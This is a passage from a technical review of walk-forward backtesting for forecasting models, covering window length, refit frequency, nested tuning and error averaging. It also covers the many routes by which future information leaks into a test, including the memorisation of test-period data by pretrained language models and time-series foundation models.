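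A rolling window is useful because it drops old observations. In the example, the expanding window has a squared bias of $\big(160/(80+k)\big)^2$ after $k$ late observations, and this falls below 0.1 only after more than 400 of them. The rolling window has no bias after 20. But dropping old observations helps only if the change lasts. If the mean returned to 0 right after observation 100, the rolling window's next error would be 5.00 and the expanding window's 1.16. Relying on the rolling window there would be the same mistake as carrying the lockdown level of electricity demand forward for a year.

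The best window length depends on the speed of the drift. Consider again the series whose mean rises by 0.04 a day, where a forecaster who averages the last 50 observations has an expected squared error of 2.06. With the last $w$ observations, the error is

$$1 + \frac1w + \Big(0.04\cdot\frac{w+1}{2}\Big)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w=10$, where it is 1.15. In general, if the mean moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, Han and colleagues note that the best window length is of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$, so a drift eight times slower calls for a window four times longer.

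The best length for the training window also depends on the model. In an example from Capponi and colleagues, the slope of a relation changes by $\eta$ each period. The window that minimises their error bound scales as $\eta^{-1/2}$ for a linear model and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for a flexible kernel model. With $\eta = 0.0001$, that is 100 periods against about 250, up to constant factors. Comparing several kinds of model on one common window can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

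### How often to refit

Tashman distinguishes updating a model (giving it new data as inputs) from recalibrating it (estimating its parameters again). For classical methods such as exponential smoothing, analysts usually recalibrate at every origin. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, machine-learning models are more often updated with new inputs and retrained only periodically. For a recurrent network, even updating requires a pass through the whole series to rebuild its internal state.

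Refitting less often saves a lot of computing time. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how this affects accuracy in ten models, each trained on thousands of series. The data were 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each backtest covered one year with an expanding window, and the refit schedules ranged from weekly to never.

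For most models, the refitting schedule barely affected point forecast error, and even without any refitting the loss of accuracy was under 5%. On the weekly data, refitting less often improved accuracy. Monthly refits often cut computing time by 75%, and a single fit cut it by about 90%, though on the daily data the savings for neural networks levelled off at around 50%. Prediction intervals lost more accuracy than point forecasts, up to 5 or 6%. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also finds that models trained on many series are less affected by infrequent refits than models trained on one series each.

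These results come from stable demand, as Zanotti points out, and a structural break would change them. In the shifted-mean series, skipping the refit at origin 90 would leave the last block's error at 5.00 for both windows. Refitting after every observation instead of every tenth would lower the average error from 2.00 to 1.57 for the rolling window and from 2.43 to 2.29 for the expanding window. Because the refit schedule affects the measured error, the backtest should use the same schedule as the forecaster in practice. If a team will refit its network once a quarter, a backtest with daily refits is likely to be too optimistic whenever the data drift.

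Zanotti suggests monitoring the forecast errors and refitting only when they exceed a threshold, a compromise that the experiments did not test. To backtest this rule, the analyst has to run the trigger inside the loop too, using only the errors already observed at each date.

### Tuning inside the training window

Tuning has to happen inside the walk-forward loop, because choosing settings by their test errors uses the test data to build the model. The usual solution is to run a smaller backtest within each training set.

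In the 1,000-day example, an analyst at origin 500 has rows 5 to 480. They could train each candidate on rows 5 to 380 and compare the candidates on rows 400 to 480. The gap is needed here too, because the label of row 380 ends on day 400. The analyst then refits the best candidate on all rows up to 480 before forecasting from day 500. At origin 550, the analyst repeats the selection with 50 more rows and may choose different settings.

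Retuning at every outer fit multiplies the computation. With 20 candidate settings, three inner origins and ten outer fits, the analyst trains $10\times(20\times3+1)=610$ models. Tuning once at the start and keeping the settings takes 70. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) tunes once. It forecasts the volatility of eleven US shares and selects all settings on the first 252 complete observations, with a gap equal to the forecast horizon in both selection and the final test. This avoids leakage, but it tests a procedure that never retunes, and the paper presents its conclusions as conditional on that choice.

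Zanotti also kept the settings fixed and took the most important ones from top entries in forecasting competitions on the same datasets. For the Walmart data, the entrants already had most of the test year's sales when they tuned their models, so this tuning was not strictly nested. But it affects all the refit schedules alike and probably changed the comparison between them very little.

The winning candidate's score in the inner backtest does not estimate its future error, because the analyst chose that candidate for having the lowest score. In *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity*, Souza (2026) selects the parameters of a cryptocurrency trading rule on rolling training and validation windows. Souza explicitly uses the validation results only for screening, and measures performance only on the blocks that follow.

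### One horizon or several

A forecaster often has to predict several horizons at once. For example, a shop may order stock using forecasts for each of the next 28 days, as in Zanotti's daily data. Long horizons tend to dominate an average of the errors over all 28 days. On a random walk, the best forecast is today's value, and its expected squared error $h$ days ahead is $h\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the daily change. The 28 expected errors add up to $406\sigma^2$, of which the first week contributes 7% and the last week 43%. A model that is much better at forecasting tomorrow would therefore hardly improve its average.

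Reporting each horizon separately avoids this problem but leaves more numbers to compare. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that different features and methods can work well for a one-step forecast and a 400-step forecast. Short-term autocorrelation may matter most at one step, and trend and seasonality at 400. It also recommends using enough origins to produce a good number of forecasts at each horizon, which a single hold-out cannot do for a single series.

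The horizon also determines which rows are usable. At origin $t$, a model for one-day forecasts can train on rows up to $t-1$, while a model for 28-day forecasts has to stop at row $t-28$. If one network produces all 28 forecasts together, its one-day forecasts also lose the latest 27 rows, unless the analyst lets it train on partly complete rows.

### Averaging by origin, by series or by date

A backtest on several series can average its errors over forecasts or over dates, and the two averages can differ. Suppose a backtest covers 100 shares in its first year, with a mean squared error of 1, and 300 shares in its second year, with a mean squared error of 3. The average over all forecasts is 2.5, but the average over dates is 2.0. The first measures the error of a typical forecast, and the second measures the error on a typical day. The second is usually more relevant for someone who invests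 in all available shares every day, because shares tend to move together, so 300 errors on one day provide much less evidence than 300 independent errors would.

Averaging by series gives every product or share the same weight, however long its history. The errors need a common scale, because otherwise a product that sells thousands of units a day dominates one that sells three. Zanotti divides each series' mean squared error by that of a naive forecast on its training data and takes the square root, so values below 1 roughly mean an improvement on the naive forecast. A drawback is that the scale comes from past data, so if a series becomes more volatile in the test period, its scaled error rises even when the model performs as well relative to the naive forecast as before.

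Counting wins can rank models differently from averaging their losses, because a model can win often by small margins and lose occasionally by large ones. Lis and colleagues compared models on 33 combinations of share and horizon. With an expanding window, a linear model that used past volatility and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, won the most combinations, but the naive forecast had the lowest average loss at every horizon. The naive forecast had an unusual advantage here because the target was built from volatility estimates over the previous 252 trading days, which change very little from one day to the next.

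The backtest average depends on how the test blocks are weighted. Schnaubelt describes a variant that tests each model on all the data after its origin, instead of only the next block, and gives each origin equal weight in the average. On the shifted-mean series, this variant raises the expanding window's average from 2.43 to 3.69, which is close to the deployment error of 3.56. It is close only because the late observations appear in four or five test sets each and the early ones in at most three. If the break had come earlier and the last regime had been calm, the same weighting could have made the estimate worse.

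### Choosing the window when parameters shift

The best window depends on an unknown drift, so one option is to choose it from the data. After a single break, the best window sometimes includes observations from before the break. Suppose the mean of a series with noise variance 1 shifted by 0.25 twenty observations ago. An average of the last 20 observations has a squared error of 0.050, all of it from noise. An average of the last 100 also has 0.050, mostly from bias. An average of the last 33 has 0.040, because the few older observations reduce the noise by more than they add in bias. Pesaran and Timmermann made this point in 2007 and proposed two ways to choose the window. Their tradeoff method estimates the date and size of the break and computes the window that best balances bias and noise. Their cross-validation method, a small backtest, holds back the end of the sample and picks the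 start date whose forecasts do best there.

*Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* (Hirano and Wright, 2018) compares these methods and adds a Laplace variant. In its simulations, the backtest uses the last tenth of the sample, which is only ten forecasts when there are 100 observations, so the winning start date is partly luck. The Laplace variant instead averages over start dates, weighting each date $h$ in proportion to $\exp\!\big(-C(h)/2\hat\sigma^2\big)$, where $C(h)$ is the total squared error for that date and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance. For example, suppose $\hat\sigma^2=1$ and there are two candidates, start date 10 with an error of 10 and start date 60 with an error of 8. The backtest picks 60, and the Laplace variant picks about 47.

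The table shows some of their results for 100 observations with independent noise of variance 1. Each entry is the squared error in forecasting the mean, multiplied by 100. The whole-sample figures come from a direct calculation.

| Window | No change | Mean shifts by 1 halfway | Mean drifts randomly, 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 1.0 | 26 | 35 |
| From the estimated break | 5.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
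| Chosen by backtest | 4.4 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Laplace variant | 1.7 | 3.7 | 15.5 |

When nothing changes, choosing the window by backtest gives more than four times the error of using all the data. When the mean does change, every method has a far lower error than using the whole sample. Estimating the break works best when there is one break, and the backtest works best under the fast random drift, where there is no single break. The Laplace variant is a good compromise in many settings but reacts too slowly to a recent break. With a shift three quarters of the way through the sample, its error is 16.7, against 7.6 for the ordinary backtest.

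Hirano and Wright also stress that every candidate window must be tested on the same dates. The noise in the test values is then common to all candidates and cancels out of the comparison. If the test dates differ, this noise obscures the differences between the windows.

On real data the gains were at best small. Hirano and Wright used a simple autoregression to forecast 210 quarterly US economic series one quarter ahead, with the series transformed to be roughly stationary. Choosing the window by backtest gave errors 1.7% higher on average than using the whole sample, and the two Laplace versions gave errors 0.1% and 0.5% lower. The transformation may have left little drift to adapt to.

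Han and colleagues instead choose a window of recent test results for comparing models. Their method is designed to select the window that best balances stale data against noise. They tested it against fixed windows on the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which changes slowly, and on apartment prices in Dubai, which change more abruptly. For the preprints, the best fixed window was 64 weeks, with an error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0067 for one week and 0.0024 for the adaptive method. For the apartments, the best fixed window was four months, with an error of 0.069, compared with 0.091 for 64 months and 0.071 for the adaptive method. The adaptive method was never the best, but it avoided the worst choices on both datasets without anyone having to know which kind of drift to expect.

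Capponi and colleagues use a refined version of this method to choose the model and its training window together. Every month from 1990 to 2016, they fitted linear models and random forests on windows ranging from one month to the whole history, selected one of them, and used it to forecast the next month's returns of 17 US industry portfolios. They measured the out-of-sample $R^2$, the share by which squared error falls relative to always forecasting zero. It was 0.049 for adaptive selection, 0.043 for the best fixed validation window (all of the available history), and 0.035 for five-fold cross-validation on the latest 36 months.

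Capponi and colleagues tried three training windows, and none was best throughout. The 32-month window did best in the 1990 recession, the 128-month window in the 2001 recession, and the whole history in the 2008 financial crisis. A long window can do better than a short one in a crisis because it may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one.

Within each month, they randomly assigned 80% of the trading days to training and 20% to validation, so the validation days lie between training days. This weakens the inner comparison, because a candidate can score well on validation by having trained on other days from the same month. It does not inflate the reported 0.049, since the final test is always on a later month, but a strictly forward inner comparison might have selected different models.

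Rossi and Inoue (2012) warn in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that trying many window lengths and reporting the best one can amount to data snooping. They propose tests that take a wide range of window sizes into account.

Even a fully nested selection can use only errors that have already occurred. Suppose the analyst lets the backtest choose between the expanding window and the rolling window of 20 in the shifted-mean series. At origin 80, both have scored 1 on every block. At origin 90, both have also scored 5 on the latest block, so the only difference is the noise in the rolling window's shorter average, which slightly favours the expanding window. The analyst therefore keeps the expanding window and gets an error of 4.16 on the next block. The rolling window's advantage first appears at observation 100, twenty observations after the break. Refitting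 after every observation would reveal it sooner but require ten times as many fits.

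## By what other routes does future information leak into a test?

A walk-forward backtest trains each model only on rows whose labels have arrived by the forecast origin, but later information can still enter when the analyst prepares the features, picks the series to include or decides when to stop training. If the model is pretrained on a large collection of text or series, its parameters may also already reflect the test period. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) separates feature leakage, which comes through inputs that were unavailable at the time of the forecast, from parametric leakage, which comes through the model's weights. Careful data preparation can remove feature leakage but not parametric leakage.

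### Windows built before the split

Neural networks for forecasting usually train on windows, each a row of lagged values with its target. Cutting the whole series into windows before dividing them into training and test sets is convenient, but the two sets then share some values because neighbouring windows overlap.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this matters for a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent neural network, using 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017. The leaky pipeline built windows before dividing the data, while the clean one divided the data first and built windows within each part. They compared a two-way split (80% training, 20% test), a three-way split (70% training, 10% validation, 20% test) and contiguous 10-fold cross-validation, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table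 shows the percentage by which the leaky pipeline's root mean squared error (RMSE) was lower than the clean one's.

| Days in window | Days ahead | Two-way | Three-way | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

The largest effect of the leak is a 20.5% fall in RMSE, from 2.89 to 2.30. The two-way split shows almost no leak because no training window contains a test target. With a target one day ahead, the last training target comes one day before the first test target. The test windows take some inputs from the training period, but a forecaster would have known those values. In 10-fold cross-validation, most test blocks also have training windows after them, and the nearest of these use test targets as inputs.

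Leakage probably doesn't account for all of the 20.5%. At two days ahead, the clean 10-fold RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs, compared with 0.01 for the leaky one. The leaky 10-fold error was also lower at two days ahead (1.68) than at one day ahead (1.86), although error usually grows with the forecast horizon. And if a program joins the training data on either side of a test block before it builds windows, some windows span the gap, which would raise the clean error for a reason unrelated to leakage. The study covers one series and one network, so its ranking of the three schemes is more useful than its percentages.

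Building windows separately in each part also wastes the first few test days, which have no inputs. It is better to assign each window to a part by the date its target becomes known, as the walk-forward procedure does with rows, and to let test windows take inputs from any earlier date.

### Scaling, filling gaps and smoothing

Neural networks train more easily on scaled data, so analysts often begin by subtracting a series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute these statistics from the whole series, every training row carries a little information about the test period. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* lists this as a common mistake, along with smoothing or decomposing the whole series before the split.

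In the shifted-mean series, the mean of all 100 observations is 0.4, while the mean of the first 80 is 0. Suppose a neural network is trained with such a heavy penalty on large weights that it predicts a scaled value close to zero. If the scaling is fitted to the whole series, the network's forecast is about 0.4 and its expected squared error on the late observations is about $1+1.6^2=3.56$. If the scaling is fitted only to the first 80 observations, the forecast is about 0 and the error is about 5.00. Ordinary linear regression with an intercept would give the same forecasts either way, because its coefficients adjust to undo the scaling.

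Scaling each full series to run from 0 to 1 leaks more future information. If the highest value up to the forecast origin is 0.6, the series must reach 1 later. A model trained on many such series can learn to forecast a rise whenever the maximum so far is low.

Filling in missing values can leak future information in a similar way. Suppose a log price follows a random walk with daily variance $\sigma^2$, the value on the origin day $t$ is missing, and the analyst fills it with the midpoint of its neighbours, $\tfrac12(P_{t-1}+P_{t+1})$. The best forecast of $P_{t+1}$ from the known data is $P_{t-1}$, with an error variance of $2\sigma^2$. A naive forecast that repeats the filled value has an error of $\tfrac12(r_t+r_{t+1})$, with a variance of only $\sigma^2/2$. Carrying the last known value forward avoids the leak.

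Centred filters can leak the answer completely. A three-day centred average is $m_t=\tfrac13(P_{t-1}+P_t+P_{t+1})$, so

$$3m_t-P_{t-1}-P_t=P_{t+1}.$$

A linear regression with the centered three-day average $m_t$, $P_t$ and $P_{t-1}$ as features will forecast a random walk without error, because $m_t$ includes $P_{t+1}$. A chronological split does not remove this leak, since the future value is part of a feature dated $t$. A trailing filter does remove it, because it averages only values up to time $t$, but its output lags. A trailing 21-day average describes the series as it was ten days earlier.

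The general rule is to recompute every scale, filter, decomposition and summary feature at each forecast origin, using only data up to that origin. Features that are slow to compute can make the backtest take a long time. The time of day when data become available also matters. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* gives the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics over the whole day. The model can't run before midnight, so people who work from nine to five see its forecast only on the day it predicts.

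### Revised figures and surviving firms

A dataset downloaded today often differs from the one that existed at the forecast origin. Statistical agencies revise economic figures for months or years after first publishing them, and companies restate their accounts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many data repositories no longer hold the original numbers, so a backtest that starts in 2000 may use Enron's corrected earnings two years before they were published.

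Suppose the final figure for a month explains 20% of the variance of next month's sales, and the first estimate equals the final figure plus independent noise of the same variance. The first estimate then explains only 10%. A backtest on final figures would show twice the explanatory power that a forecaster could have got from the first estimate.

A point-in-time database prevents leakage from revised data by storing each version of a figure with its publication date. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps one for US macroeconomic data. Even with such a database, the latest values at any forecast origin are first estimates, while older ones have been revised. A model trained on the revised values therefore learns a relation that its live inputs don't follow. Training on first estimates solves this if the database goes back far enough.

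Survivorship bias comes from the choice of series. Suppose an analyst backtests a trading rule on the firms listed today. Ten years ago there were 100 firms. Ten failed and their shareholders lost everything, while the other 90 gained 8% each. An investor who bought all 100 lost 2.8%, but the backtest includes only the survivors and shows a gain of 8%. The bias is worst for rules that buy troubled firms, because every troubled firm still on the list recovered. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests with the FINSABER framework in which much of the excess return attributed to language models vanished after controls for survivorship and look-ahead bias. To avoid survivorship bias, the analyst needs the list of firms as it stood at each origin, including the final returns of those that later disappeared.

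### Other series from the same dates

Many forecasting models train on thousands of series at once. A split that is chronological within each series can still leak future information if the training periods end on different dates. For example, a model might train on one country's sales through December 2020 and then forecast another's from January 2020, after learning from the first series how the pandemic affected sales.

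*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024. Two models forecast metro ridership, which neither had seen in training. The first trained on bus, road and train ridership up to the start of the test period, and the second trained on the same series through the end of the test period. The mean absolute error was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, 43% lower.

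Nearly all the training series in Madrid moved with the target, which is close to a worst case. Meyer and colleagues therefore tested a weaker leak. They trained a small transformer, a type of neural network, on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. One version's training data included the seven indices up to December 2019, and the other's included them up to December 2020. Until 1 May, the second version had a mean absolute error of about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the first, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May the errors were practically equal (108.3 and 108.7), so the advantage was specific to the crash.

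To prevent leakage between series, the analyst has to cut them all at the same calendar date, including different versions of one series. If hourly demand is in the training data, daily demand over the same dates is not a clean test.

### Stopping on the test block

A neural network's error on new data usually falls during training and then rises as the network begins to fit noise. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving. A split into only training and test blocks has no separate validation data, so an analyst who uses early stopping has to rely on the error on the test block.

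If the true error is 1.00 throughout the last 20 passes over the training data, and the measured error varies around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of the 20 measurements will average about 0.96. In practice the measurements come from the same test rows and vary together, so stopping at the lowest one understates the error by less than this. Drift can increase the bias, because the stopping point then adapts to a regime the model should not have seen yet.

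The remedy is the same as for tuning. The analyst uses a validation period inside the training window to choose when to stop training, then refits on all data up to the forecast origin for the same number of passes.

### Models that already cover the test dates

The analyst can fix all these leaks because they control the pipeline, but they don't control how a large language model was trained. Its developer trained it once, on text up to some training cutoff, and retraining it at every origin of a backtest would be too expensive. If the cutoff is December 2023 and the backtest starts in 2015, its training text may describe what happened after every origin.

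Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, had memorized economic data. They gave it only the name of a variable and a date, and asked for the value. For dates from 1990 to the cutoff, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 for GDP growth. For later dates, the average errors were 0.26 for unemployment and 0.95 for GDP growth.

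Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to ignore the future did not help. When instructed to use no information after 2010, it correctly judged whether quarterly GDP growth exceeded 2.5% for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its real cutoff. After the real cutoff its accuracy was 40%, though over only about five quarters. They also prove that outputs alone can't show what produced an answer under such an instruction, because a good answer could come from skill or memory, and a poor one from lack of skill or from a model imitating ignorance.

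Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked language models more than 197,000 questions about the finances of US companies and found that the models' answers were more accurate for larger companies and recent years. Leakage from a model's training data is therefore most likely in backtests on well-known shares in recent years.

A model that can recall an outcome doesn't necessarily use it in its forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, built a test of whether it does. For each firm and date, they asked Llama-3.3-70B whether the share price went up or down, giving it no other information and allowing "unknown" as an answer. The total probability on "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model recalls the day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the share price rose by about 318% during the day, the model put a probability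 of about 0.9999 on "up".

The researchers then gave the model news headlines and had it forecast the next day's return. Within the training period, a one-step improvement in the model's signal was associated with a 0.21% higher return. When recall was one standard deviation stronger, this effect was 0.067 percentage points, or about a third, larger. In 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the link between recall and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One year of returns is a small sample, but the average recall probability also fell almost to zero right after the cutoff, which is hard to explain unless the recall came from training data.

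*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) provides a counterexample, using a 2026 language model to simulate households and forecast US consumer sentiment. Given a month's economic data without a date, the model named the exact month 81% of the time. But the errors it made when recalling sentiment did not appear in the simulation's forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts drew on the data supplied. A model's exposure to the test period therefore has to be measured separately from the effect of that exposure on its score.

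### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The obvious check is to compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) did this on 120 search-trend series. The errors of two language models rose by about 13% after their June 2024 cutoff, while those of two models pretrained only on time series changed by less than 2%. A harder later period is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

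The 13% could still reflect something other than leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a language model has more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its accuracy would decline with time even without leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could be in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions.

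They also prove that more data can't fix this. The observed loss before the cutoff is the leak-free loss minus the reduction caused by the leak. If the observed loss is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the leak-free loss could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and the observed scores would be the same in every case. To narrow the range, an analyst needs a reference from outside the backtest, such as a similar model with an earlier or later cutoff.

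A small amount of recall can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a forecast made without recall gives an event a probability of 0.6, and the event happens. The squared error is $0.4^2=0.16$. If recall moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the squared error falls to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the original squared error.

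Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on a leak of known size. They trained two copies of one language model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the news articles in one copy's training text gave the outcomes of forecasting questions and those in the other's left them out. The leak improved squared error by about 0.01 with one article per question, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. It did not improve error on questions without articles. With 64 articles per question, the improvement was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth.

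Among the real models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its documented cutoff. Five models with apparent gaps showed no significant leak after Zhang and Stadie subtracted the change in a comparison model, but these tests could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.05 to 0.10, so they could have missed smaller leaks.

### Benchmarks inside the training data

Time-series foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of series and applied to new ones without refitting. Developers and evaluators draw on the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 such models and found that only 6% had not been used to train any of them. The same data also circulate under several names, as with one electricity dataset that appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". *TSFMAudit* (2026) adds that a series can reappear after rescaling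 or resampling, so exact matching misses many overlaps.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much Chronos, a family of foundation models, benefits from having trained on the test data, using daily US rainfall. They matched 299 test windows value by value to Chronos's published training files and compared them with 300 windows from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Chronos did worse on the windows it had trained on. After adjusting for the greater difficulty of those windows, they found that any advantage from training on them was at most 5.2% of the model's loss, or 5.7% if nearby gauges count as one group.

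They also planted copies of series in the training data of six models. Exact copies never produced a detectable gain in Moirai, but did in the other five after 8 to 80 exposures. They estimate that each day of the rainfall records appeared in only about one of Chronos's training samples. This is consistent with the small effect, but it applies to one variable and one model family. Thousands of articles describe a famous price crash, so it appears in a language model's training data far more often than one gauge's rainfall appears in Chronos's.

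Yang and colleagues found that a common error measure was identical for small and large models on at least 97% of the windows. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. Such a measure can't reveal a leak because it can't distinguish between the models.

### What the remedies cost

**Testing only after the cutoff** removes direct memorisation if the cutoff is right. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users, and that later training stages or a chatbot's built-in instructions can add newer facts. The model's release date is a safe starting point for the test as long as its weights don't change. Starting a few months after the stated cutoff is less reliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) estimates when a model's knowledge ends by asking it about more than 2,000 dated economic and financial facts.

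The main drawback of testing a language model only on months after its training cutoff is the small sample. A test with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power needs about 194 months to distinguish a forecaster who gets the direction of a monthly series right 60% of the time from one who guesses. That is about 16 years, and no language model stays in use that long. The months after a cutoff are also likely to cover a single regime.

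Using later data also doesn't make a test representative of other subjects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasters on data from January 2026 onward, after the release of every pretrained model in the test. The pretrained models won on five of seven groups of series. Their largest gain, 28% over the best classical method, was on weekly Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the training data of TimesFM, one of the models. That gain is real for someone who forecasts page views, but the score is too optimistic for someone who forecasts hospital admissions.

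**Models trained on dated snapshots** make a long backtest possible, because each version trains only on text from before its date and the analyst can switch versions as the origin moves. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a new model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens for each date, and tests such models on portfolios built from news sentiment. With look-ahead, the average return of DatedGPT's own portfolio rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and its Sharpe ratio, the return relative to its volatility, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. The return for a fine-tuned model from another family rose from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points, while a third family showed no such gain.

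These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the backtest evaluates a different forecaster from the one most people would deploy. They also depend on correct dates. Paleka and colleagues show that web pages often change while their stated publication date stays the same. A search for the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize winner, restricted to months before the award, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize.

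**Removing names and dates** is easy but unreliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed companies, numbers, places and dates from earnings call transcripts. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93% of the time. Even when a model can't identify the call, it may still recognise the industry or the economic climate, so future information can still leak. Masking also deletes facts that a real forecaster would use.

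Another option is to suppress the memory when the model produces its answer. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) estimates how strongly a model remembers a given company and date, and reduces the memory's influence accordingly. For one of the five models tested, this lowered the average backtested return by 67%. For the three larger models, results in 2025, after the training period, barely changed. This is what we would expect if the method removed mostly memory, but the test used only five very large US companies. The proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues also still applies, so nobody can verify from the outputs that the memory is gone.

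**Live forecasting** records each forecast before the outcome exists, which rules out leakage through weights, revisions and features. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. These forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale, although prompted forecasts for past dates had matched standard benchmarks.

A test on data from after a model's release falls short of a live test, because an analyst who runs it once the outcomes are known can still adjust settings after seeing the scores. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which forecasts the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, makes this distinction about its own results. Its hold-out data came after the models' release, but the researchers ran the forecasts when the outcomes were already known. The study therefore also keeps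 a log of forecasts issued while most of the target hours are still in the future.

Live tests are slow. A year of monthly forecasts gives only 12 outcomes, and by then a newer model has usually replaced the one under test. Live tests also can't show how a model would have performed during the 2008 financial crisis.

Even questions asked before their outcomes were known can leak future information if someone selects them afterwards. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. In a test run in 2025, the question could only have been settled as "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another were settled early in this way. To avoid this, the analyst should keep only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

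### Checks that expose a leak

In a **shuffled-target test**, the analyst destroys any real predictability and reruns the whole pipeline. Any remaining skill comes from a leak. For a price forecaster, the analyst shuffles the daily returns, rebuilds the prices from them, and then recomputes all features and labels. With the centred three-day average, the rerun would still forecast every price perfectly and reveal the leak. If the analyst shuffled only the finished target column, the average would no longer match the targets, and the leak would stay hidden. This test doesn't detect survivorship, revisions or a language model's memory, since the shuffled returns never happened and no model can remember them.

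Many price and wind series are close to a random walk, for which no method beats a naive forecast that repeats the last value. A large gain over that forecast on such a series is more likely to be a leak than a discovery. Moghadasi and Ghaderi included daily exchange rates for this reason, and none of their 13 methods differed significantly from a seasonal naive forecast. Their other results are more credible because the test found no difference where none should exist.

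An analyst can check data preparation for leaks by deleting everything after a forecast origin, rerunning the pipeline on the shortened file, and comparing the features and forecasts at that origin with those from the full file. If they differ by more than the randomness of training would explain, later data influenced them. This test detects whole-series scaling, centred filters and interpolated gaps, and it doesn't require reading the code. It misses data revisions and survivorship bias unless the shortened file is the version that people could have downloaded on that date.

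For a pretrained model, the analyst moves the assumed training cutoff instead. If there is a real leak, accuracy should drop at the model's own cutoff and not at other dates. Zhang and Stadie tried this on dated programming problems, where contamination is well documented. The share of problems solved fell by 9.0 percentage points at GPT-4o's cutoff and by 9.5 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, with no significant drop at any other date they tried. The method needs many test cases close to the cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which studies language models that read central-bank statements, finds too few mixed outcomes within a year to tell whether a model remembers individual quarters. For monthly or quarterly series, a date-only question like the one about Kodak is often the only practical check. It can show that a model remembers an outcome, but it can't rule out that the model does.

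## What does a backtest's average error estimate, and how uncertain is it?

A backtest's average error is easy to misread, even when the backtest has no leaks. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 complete rows of data, one per day. They train a model on the first 500, test it on the next 50, refit it on all 550, and continue with an expanding window until the data run out. The ten models make a total of 500 forecasts, with a mean squared error of, say, 1.17. The analyst will then deploy an eleventh model to forecast days outside those 500.

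### The average risk of ten models

*Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity* (Staněk, 2021) defines the target of a backtest as an expected loss over both the value to forecast and the data in the training window, so any particular fitted model may have a different error.

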